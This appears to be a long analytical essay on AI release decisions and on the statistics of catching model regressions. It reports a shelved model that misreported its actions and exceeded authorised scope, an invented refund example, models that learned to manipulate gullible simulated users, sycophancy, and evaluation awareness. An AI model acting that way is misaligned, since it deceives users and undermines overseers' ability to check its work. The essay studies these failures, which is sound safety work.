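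Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

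*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that OpenAI had to weigh one of the model's strengths, its increased persistence, against the second fault, its unauthorised behaviour.

An invented example shows why the two are hard to separate. A user asks an assistant to get a refund from a hotel, but the hotel's online form doesn't work. A model that gives up easily reports the problem and stops. A more persistent one may find the address of the complaints department and write to it, as the user would have wished. Or it may accept a voucher instead of the money without asking. If it then tells the user that it has obtained the refund, it has committed both faults Jain described. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks can encourage everything the persistent model does here, unless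 the reward distinguishes writing to the hotel from accepting the voucher.

It is also hard to decide how to weigh persistence against overstepping. Suppose an old model finishes 700 of 1,000 tasks and exceeds its permission in 10, while a new one finishes 800 and exceeds its permission in 20. If the company counts each overstep as cancelling five finished tasks, the new model scores higher, 700 to 650. If each overstep cancels 15, the old model scores higher, 550 to 500. The two tie at 10, so a team that is keen to launch the new model has an incentive to choose a lower figure. A blocking check avoids this problem by setting a limit on oversteps that applies no matter how many tasks the model finishes.

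The press reports don't show which method OpenAI used. Jain referred to a bar, which suggests a fixed limit, but Beaumont described weighing one thing against another, which suggests a trade-off. Comparison with the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, may also have made the decision stricter than it would have been a few months earlier. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra and still no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model ChatGPT users had in August. OpenAI had also tightened its alignment thresholds that summer, after a security incident involving one of its research models.

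OpenAI's only evidence of a problem with GPT-4o was its testers' unease, but with GPT-6.1 Astra it had measurements that identified the faults. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, attributes the decision to two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on how the model reported its actions. Zeff reports that researchers' concerns also played a part, but says they arose during internal testing, and none of these reports mentions spot checks. Tests don't always find the problem first. In the case OpenAI described in July 2026, limited use by staff led the company to pause access.

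The tests that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra could have been wrong about how it would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse in tests than in real work, like the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, its failing score exaggerated the fault, and OpenAI lost some weeks of sales of a good model. That is a smaller mistake than releasing a model that acts without permission and misreports the result, since users can't correct an action they don't know about.

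### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, seven weeks after the announcement about GPT-6.1. Astra regressed in honesty and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1.

OpenAI therefore doesn't block every release that shows a decline in honesty. GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1's, or OpenAI may consider an omission less serious than a false statement. It may also have given more weight to improvements elsewhere. Jain gave no scores for GPT-6.1 in the statements the press quoted, so readers of those reports can't tell how far it fell short or how close GPT-6.2 came to failing too.

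The shelving looks like an exception compared with other recent releases. In each of those releases, the company knew of a regression and reported it.

| Model | Regression | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Some conversations about suicide and self-harm | Released, with a new system prompt in Anthropic's own chat service |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Difficult tests on self-harm | Released, because tests with real users showed no increase in bad replies |
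| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Released, while OpenAI continued to investigate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Honesty about its actions, and staying within authorised tasks | Not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Leaving out known obstacles in its reports | Released |

A regression alone doesn't usually stop a launch, because a new model changes thousands of behaviours at once and some will almost always get worse. The companies seem to ask whether they can repair or contain the fault, and whether other evidence is reassuring. In GPT-6.1, two faults made each other worse, and OpenAI apparently had no quick repair for them.

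OpenAI probably also lost little by holding the model back, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a launch, though a company whose current model had fallen well behind a rival's would face a harder choice.

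In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may raise its scores without fixing the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds outside those tests. The same concern applies to tests that companies build from past failures, which a later section describes.

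### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6.1 Astra, set the pass mark, interpreted the results and decided how much to publish. This process worked for GPT-6.1 but had failed in April 2025. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model only after the Journal had reported it. If no journalist had heard about GPT-6.1, the public might not have known it existed.

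Barez welcomed the decision but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because engineers have agreed ways of measuring brakes but not of measuring how reliably an assistant follows its instructions. Baronchelli himself said that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

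OpenAI itself makes part of the critics' case. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The company proposes common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, but it hasn't decided where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass. A shared rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back, but if the companies wrote it themselves, they would jointly set the standards they have to meet.

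The main check on commercial pressure inside OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Critics doubt that it is strong enough. Not For Private Gain (2026) examined how OpenAI had kept the agreements it made with state attorneys general when it restructured. It reported early signs that the nonprofit was exercising less oversight than those agreements intended, and suggested that the nonprofit might lack the necessary staff and access. It also acknowledged that much of the relevant information isn't public, so these concerns are a reason to ask questions but don't show that the committee has failed.

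### Outside assessors and auditors

Companies have answered these objections mainly by allowing more outside testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models to supplement its own. For GPT-5, outside groups examined, among other things, how well the model could deceive, work alone for long periods and carry out cyberattacks. A group that receives a model shortly before launch can study how it behaves, but sees little of how the company decides whether to release it.

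*Embedded assessors* work inside the company and can see more than other outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

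OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers work by four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The arrangements also include procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and talking to employees.

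An assessor with this kind of access could find out things that no system card reports, such as how often the Safety Advisory Group's advice is rejected, or what score GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed. Whether anyone does so depends on the agreed scope. Transluce's project, for example, covers the quality of OpenAI's evaluations, not whether managers act on the results. A request to delay a report can also matter when a company replaces its models every few weeks, since the report may appear after the model it describes has been replaced.

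Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners makes its arrangement with METR sound stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish an unfavourable report, which would make it embarrassing for Anthropic to release the model, but Anthropic still decides whether to release it. Anthropic could also choose not to continue the arrangement.

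The newest commitments involve the US government. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that the six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield had responded to that news by calling for clear regulation with enforceable limits, led by governments rather than AI companies. Voluntary audits fall short of this, but they extend outside scrutiny to companies that have disclosed less about their release decisions than OpenAI and Anthropic.

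The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor can easily check whether a model had its safety review before launch and whether the right people approved it, but it is harder to check whether the pass mark was high enough. If the standards follow the existing frameworks, auditors may not review updates that only make a popular assistant more flattering or less reliable.

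## What a few conversations and a large test suite can each detect

A company can apply its release rules only to faults it has found. In April 2025, GPT-4o's testers sensed something that OpenAI's automated tests had missed, while Anthropic found the 3% drop in Claude Code only when it ran a wider set of automated tests. Simple probability explains much of this difference. A large test suite can detect small changes, but only in what it measures. A person can notice a change that nobody thought to test for, but will usually miss it if it is rare.

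### The chance that a tester notices a fault

Suppose a fault appears in a share r of conversations, and a tester who meets it recognises it with probability q. The tester then notices the fault in any one conversation with probability rq and fails to notice it with probability 1 − rq. The chance of failing in all n conversations is (1 − rq)^n, so the chance of noticing the fault at least once is:

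1 − (1 − rq)^n

| Fault | r | q | n | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and obvious | 20% | 100% | 30 | 99.9% |
| Common but subtle | 20% | 25% | 30 | 79% |
| Rare but obvious | 0.8% | 100% | 100 | 55% |
| Rare and subtle | 0.8% | 10% | 100 | 8% |

One person can hold thirty short conversations in an afternoon, which is usually enough to notice a fault that appears in one conversation out of five. The 0.8% in the table is the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted in early August 2025. The replies to those requests were worse than usual but often looked like ordinary mediocre answers, so the last row probably reflects a tester's situation better than the row above it.

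The same arithmetic shows that a clean result proves little. Even if testers recognise every fault they meet, a fault rate of up to about 3/n leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none in n conversations. Thirty clean conversations are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 10%. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends the rule but also advises checking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects, which corresponds to q here. If testers recognise only a quarter of the faults they meet, thirty clean conversations are consistent with a rate of up to about 40%.

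Automated safety tests have the same limit when used to look for rare events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful reply to any of 520 harmful requests. Suppose an evaluator initially thought the model's true failure rate was equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. On Kaur's figures, the clean result should cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the evaluator learns very little, because the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%.

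People may also become worse at recognising a fault as it becomes rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. The miss rate can rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become scarce, mainly because searchers require more evidence before they report one. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. Reading conversations is a different task, but if the effect carries over, the formula overestimates how well readers detect rare faults when q was measured on common ones.

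### How many questions a test needs

An automated test scores every reply, whereas a bored human reader may overlook a wrong one. But its results can be hard to interpret, because any model gets some questions wrong and the number depends partly on chance.

Suppose the current version of a model answers 70% of a certain kind of question correctly and an update would answer 67%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, which statisticians call 80% *power*. It also accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which for one answer per question comes to:

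n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm, 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power, and d is the difference the team wants to detect. V is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores, which measures how much that difference varies from question to question.

If each version answers its own separate set of questions, the calculation is:

- variance for the current version: 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.2100
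- variance for the update: 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.2211
- V: 0.2100 + 0.2211 = 0.4311
- n: 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.03² ≈ 3,750 questions for each version

The team can save most of this work by giving both versions the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements matter. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built a test for worsened models on this principle at Amazon. They put the typical rate of disagreement between a model and a cheaper-to-run version of it at about 10%. In the example, the current version might be the only one to succeed on 6.5% of questions and the update the only one on 3.5%:

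- V: 0.065 + 0.035 − 0.03² = 0.0991
- n: 7.84 × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 860 questions, which both versions answer

Halving the size of a loss quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a fall of 0.8 percentage points, the most that Anthropic's early misrouting could have caused, takes about 12,000 questions. Kübler and colleagues could still confirm a loss of only 0.3% by comparing answers question by question across several benchmarks. They also suggest dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, which in one case removed almost half of a benchmark while keeping most of the useful questions.

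### Why small test suites are noisy

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sources of chance variation. A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and another equally good set of questions might happen to be harder. Averaging many runs of the same test reduces only the variation in answers.

Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50% and a team ignores that they answered the same problems, it needs a gap of 11 points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Without these steps, a team couldn't rule out chance as the reason a model's score fell by 5 points.

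Tests of coding agents are often smaller still, because each task takes a long time to run. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examines a set of 48 tasks. If two equally good agents get different results on five tasks, one of them will win all five by luck 6.25% of the time, which is slightly too often to pass the 5% test. With six tasks, the figure is 3.1%. The smallest gap that can count as evidence is therefore six tasks out of 48, or 12.5 percentage points. In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, and the true gap has to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

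Adding questions helps less if they resemble one another. A model that gets one question about a passage right is more likely to get the others right, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the margin of error on one reading test. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examined a benchmark of 33,000 questions, written with the help of a language model, and found that using more than about 2,000 of them made it little more useful. The benchmark's scores also fluctuated more from one saved copy of a model in training to the next than those of any other benchmark in the study.

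Even a model that always picks the most probable next token can give different answers on different hardware, or when a server processes the same request alongside different ones, because tiny rounding errors accumulate. A company that changes its serving software should therefore expect some answers to change even if the new software is sound, and should check whether more of them got worse than got better.

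Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If a team runs 20 independent tests on an update that changed nothing, and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance.

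### Losses hidden by averages and separate tests

Even a precise average can hide a regression. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. The newer model scored 1.6 points higher overall. But among questions that were neither too easy nor too hard to show a change, it was reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. It got worse at physics, so a physics student who complained about the update would have been right despite the higher overall score. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions on which performance had really changed.

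Testing changes one at a time can also hide losses. Suppose five adjustments each lower a model's score by one percentage point. With 860 shared questions and 10% disagreement, a team has only about a 15% chance of detecting any particular drop, and may well approve all five adjustments. About 300 questions would be enough to detect the combined five-point drop. The same thing can happen over several months if a company compares each update only with the previous one. Comparing each candidate with a much older version too would catch this slow decline.

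In that example the losses add up, but changes can also interact, as OpenAI suspected after the GPT-4o update. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions on other subjects, such as whether it would accept more resources than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose.

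A lab could make a similar mistake by testing new weights with reasoning on, testing the faster setting on the old weights, and releasing both changes together. Kaplan's experiment shows that a team should test the combination that users will get. It doesn't explain what happened when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort setting, because Kaplan created the fault deliberately and a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of it.

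### Why more A/B data can't repair a biased measure

An A/B test with millions of users can detect tiny differences, but only in what the company records. If users favor a faulty behavior, a larger test makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Suppose an update makes replies less useful, which alone would lower approval by one percentage point, and more flattering, which alone would raise it by three. The test will tend to show a gain of two points. With 1,000 ratings in each group and approval near 70%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the company would rightly be unsure whether approval had risen. With a million ratings in each group, the margin is about 0.13 points. The company would then be almost certain that approval had risen, and might release a worse model as a result.

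Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment at Microsoft's Bing that gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked better beside bad results. At Amazon, pop-up ads beat the alternative in A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that they reduced customer satisfaction and revenue in the long run.

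A company worried about flattery can instead count flattering replies in both groups, as OpenAI later did with GPT-5. But someone has to suspect flattery first, and a tester who feels uneasy about the model may be the only person who does.

### Faults that short tests can't reach

A test made of single prompts cannot reveal a fault that appears only later in a conversation, however many prompts it uses. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 real conversations in which the first reply was acceptable and a later one was not, so a test that used only the opening messages would have passed all of them.

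Answers can also become less accurate as a conversation continues. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o started lower but fell by only 8 points, so comparing only first answers would have exaggerated GPT-5's advantage. But follow-up questions may simply be harder. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by putting the same question to a model alone and at the end of a conversation on related topics. An AI judge preferred GPT-5 Chat's answer from the conversation only 40% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality. For the newer GPT-5.2, the figure was almost 48%. Some models therefore do answer worse later in a conversation, but the size of the effect varies a good deal and may be shrinking.

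Sycophancy can depend more on what a conversation contains than on how long it is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often 14 models wrongly agreed with users. Adding 32,000 tokens of technical conversation made this slightly less common on average. Adding a profile of the user made it more common in every model, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. A lab that tests for sycophancy with long but impersonal conversations might therefore miss it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also concludes that tests without context about the user may underestimate the problem.

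Spot checks share this weakness if the testers hold short conversations and start each one afresh. A tester who holds 30 conversations of three messages each is no more likely than an automated test to find a fault that appears only after an hour's break or a long history with the user. Ordinary staff use covers more of these situations. In 2026, OpenAI paused access to an internal model after watching staff use it and finding unwanted behaviour. It had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, which are hard to reproduce in a test.

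### The case against relying on impressions

The formula assumes that each conversation is a new chance to notice the fault. This is false if the testers share a blind spot, so five similar testers may detect little more than one would. If there is only a 25% chance that the testers can recognise a fault at all, their chance of detecting it can't exceed 25%, however many conversations they hold. With q = 25%, the formula would put that chance near 100% after enough conversations.

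People who test models informally tend to be alike. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about this kind of "vibe-testing". Of these, 82% had judged models this way, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested, but only 6% were non-technical. The study also used AI judges to compare two models' answers to the same programming questions from the point of view of different users. One model won 3% of the comparisons made from a beginner's point of view and 91% of those made from an advanced programmer's. The users were simulated, so real beginners might differ less from experts, but the result suggests that a few experienced engineers may misjudge what other users will like.

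Testers may also see what they expect to see. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between a five-star model and a three-star model that used less energy. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. Those who chose the three-star option were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. The model can't explain the gap, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, since people chose their own option. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people who wrongly believed that an AI was helping them with word puzzles expected to do better, and still expected it after they had finished. Warnings may not prevent such effects, since *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people given a fake AI system did better even when told to expect it to perform poorly.

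Testers who are used to the old model and know they are trying a new one may also object to any change in tone. If such objections are common, most of them will be false alarms. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they will object to 8 of the 10 bad ones and 36 of the 90 good ones, so only 18% of their objections will be to bad updates.

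Finally, impressions are hard to compare later. Itzhak and colleagues describe the findings of informal testing as scattered and hard to transfer from one setting to another. A note from March that a model "felt slightly off" doesn't help a tester decide whether the June version is worse.

### How to make impressions more useful

The simplest improvement is a *blind comparison*, in which testers see replies from the old and new versions side by side without knowing which is which. A tester who was only guessing would pick out the new version in 15 or more of 20 pairs about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a score that high. Some pairs should contain two replies from the same version. A tester who often reports a clear decline between those is reacting to the ordinary variation between replies, and the company learns how much to discount that tester's other complaints.

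There is some evidence that comparison itself helps, though it comes from tests on models, not people. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a model to recognise text from compressed copies of itself, which store each weight with fewer bits. It couldn't do this from a single text. Given texts from the original and both compressed copies together, it identified the more heavily compressed copy more than 85% of the time, but still confused the lightly compressed one with the original. Blinding also has limits. It couldn't hide which version was which in the shorter-replies update, because one set of replies would be a third shorter.

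A company can estimate q by planting known faults among the conversations that testers read. If they find 12 of 20, q is about 60% for faults of that kind. Planting faults may also keep testers alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made searchers more willing to report the rare ones that followed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes, however, that the tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to reduce.

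Counting objections is better than asking for a general verdict. Suppose each of five testers independently objects to 50% of bad updates and 15% of good ones. The company could investigate after one objection, two or three:

| Objections needed | Bad updates investigated | Good updates investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 56% |
| 2 | 81% | 16% |
| 3 (a majority) | 50% | 3% |

Two objections look like a good threshold here, because losing a few days to reading conversations is much less serious than releasing a bad update. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows mathematically that when a group can make two kinds of mistake, a majority vote is often worse than requiring a fixed number of votes, or *quorum*. In mammography, *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues,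 2015) found that combining radiologists' independent readings, by either majority or quorum, detected more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. The benefit depends on independence, so testers should write down their judgements before discussing them.

Testers should also write down what they expect to go wrong, as predictions that someone can check. In the shorter-replies example, two of the five testers thought the model sounded surer of itself. The team would release the update under a majority vote but would have to investigate under a quorum of two. The testers might predict that the new version will state more of its wrong answers without expressing doubt. The team could then collect questions that both versions get wrong and count each version's confident answers. To detect a rise in the confident share from 30% to 40%, when the versions differ on 20%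 of the questions, the team would need about 150 questions by the earlier formula (7.84 × (0.20 − 0.10²) / 0.10²). Over time, the team could also use the record of predictions to see which testers are usually right.

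## Experiments on user ratings and on tests drawn from real conversations

When testers are uneasy about an update, a company can also check user ratings and automated tests, but experiments have found weaknesses in both. People tend to rate a model higher when it takes their side, even when this makes them less willing to repair a conflict, so high ratings are a poor reason to release some kinds of update. Automated tests can predict a model's real behaviour better when they start from real conversations, but the 92% accuracy reported for OpenAI's version of this method is based on only 13 comparisons.

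### Early studies of user feedback

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, analysed a large set of people's choices between two replies from an AI assistant. Companies use this kind of data in post-training. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the features that best predicted which reply people chose. People also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

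A year later, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from other language models playing the part of users. The models learned to manipulate these simulated users into giving good feedback. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to target them and behave well with everyone else, which an average rating would hardly show. The researchers had deliberately made some of the simulated users gullible, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in a real product.

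Both studies came out before OpenAI added its thumbs-up reward to GPT-4o in April 2025, and neither tested how a sycophantic model affects its users.

### How people rate a model that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines personal advice, where a model can flatter people by approving of what they did. Such flattery is harder to test for than agreement with a false statement, because questions like whether someone was right to skip their sister's wedding have no answer key.

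The researchers first measured how common such approval was in 11 leading models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in all of these posts, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The forum's verdicts are not definitive, and the researchers note that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms.

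They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about an invented quarrel in which the forum would have blamed the narrator. Each person read an AI reply that either backed the narrator or didn't, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot approved of people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was not sycophantic. The table shows how people who got sycophantic replies differed, in their average answers, from those who didn't.

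| Answers on a seven-point scale | Invented quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. Each experiment was in effect a small A/B test that the sycophantic version would have won. A company that counted returning users instead of thumbs ratings would still have this problem, since flattery also made people more willing to return. HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, reportedly did well on both measures.

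Nobody could check who had been right in the quarrels in the second experiment, and some participants may have deserved support. But both groups should have contained about the same number of such people, so the extra certainty came from the chatbot. This may be because the sycophantic version mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

A bigger uncertainty is how long the effects last. Participants answered right after one conversation. Some might have apologised the following week anyway, or tired of constant approval if they had kept using the chatbot. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that people tire of it, and these experiments can't show whether they do.

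### The case for trusting ratings

Users know things about their own work that a handful of testers can't know for every job. A nurse who asks for a summary of a patient's notes can tell whether it left out what the next shift needs, and a programmer can tell whether the code ran. The testers may also have unusual tastes, as suggested by the simulated comparison, in which beginners and advanced programmers preferred different models.

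A company that overrules its users also substitutes its own taste for theirs. Some people found GPT-5 cold after GPT-4o, and nobody has shown that they were wrong about what they wanted from a conversation. Even the participants who rated sycophantic replies highly in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues were not simply mistaken, because someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may want the comfort the chatbot provided.

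But they could not see during the conversation how the comfort might harm them. A rating is therefore good evidence about things the user can check when giving it, and weak evidence about everything else. Users give a thumbs-down to code that crashes, but they give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan because the business won't fail until months later.

When an update changes how a model gives advice, a company could write to a few thousand users two weeks after they received advice to ask whether they took it and how it turned out. Many wouldn't answer, and the results would arrive too late for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Still, a few hundred answers about outcomes would help more than another million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because collecting more ratings doesn't remove their bias.

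### Tests built from past failures

In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes a different purpose for each kind of test. Fixed tests measure known risks. Monitoring and a method called Deployment Simulation show how a model behaves in training and in use. Adversarial auditing tests what else the model might do under stress.

Many fixed tests begin as real failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set consists of messages from real users that once led a model to misbehave, and OpenAI uses the scores in system cards and launch decisions. It also wrote new tests after staff tried the long-running model to which it paused access in 2026. OpenAI says it also used what it learned to improve the model's training and to add monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps. It then restored limited access.

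This kind of test is good at catching a repeat of the same fault. The test for unexpected characters that Anthropic added after the faults of 2025 should catch another Thai word in an English answer, but it could not detect the lower effort setting of 2026.

Such tests are much worse at showing how often a new model will misbehave. Suppose an old and a new model each give a bad reply to one message in 1,000, but mostly to different messages. The company collects 500 messages on which the old model failed and gives them to both models. The old model might fail on only 250 this time, because replies vary by chance, and the new model on 50. The new model then looks five times safer, even though both fail equally often in ordinary use.

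Training on messages like those in the test can widen this gap, a risk Fazl Barez described after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI introduced Deployment Simulation in June 2026 as a way to test a model on a fair sample of what users ask, instead of the hardest or most notorious cases. The details are in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who had worked on the 2024 study of user feedback, are among its authors. The method has five steps:

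1. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model and picks user messages from them at random. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A *grader*, another language model with written instructions for each known fault, counts the replies that show it. Their share of all the replies is the forecast.
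5. After the release, the same grader counts the same faults in real conversations, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

If a user spends twenty messages discussing a plan to leave a job and then asks whether to resign tomorrow, testers can remove the old model's answer and have the new model respond, given the whole discussion. They can therefore test replies late in a long conversation without having to invent a realistic question.

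Williams and colleagues tried the method on the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of fault, from sexual content that OpenAI forbids to lying about using a tool.

### What the 92% figure counts

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists as a key point that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time". The paper's claim is narrower. It compares how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted whether bad replies would become more or less common. The 27 predictions covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three OpenAI model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

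| Predictions of direction | Number | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Real rate changed less than that | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

A company learns which changes were large only after the release, so when deciding on a release, 74% is a better guide than 92% to how far it can trust a predicted rise or fall. It still makes sense to care most about large changes, partly because a tiny rise or fall may be chance.

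The simulation's advantage over the older tests is also less certain than it looks. The two methods gave different results on five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right each time. If they were equally good, one or the other would be right all five times by chance about 6% of the time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts drew no bad replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on nine of the ten large changes and the older tests on seven.

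Individual cases show how each method can mislead. In the next table, the figures for Challenging Prompts are percentages of replies that broke the rules, and the other figures are rates per 100,000 replies. Each cell lists the older model's figure first.

| Fault and models | Challenging Prompts | Simulation | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
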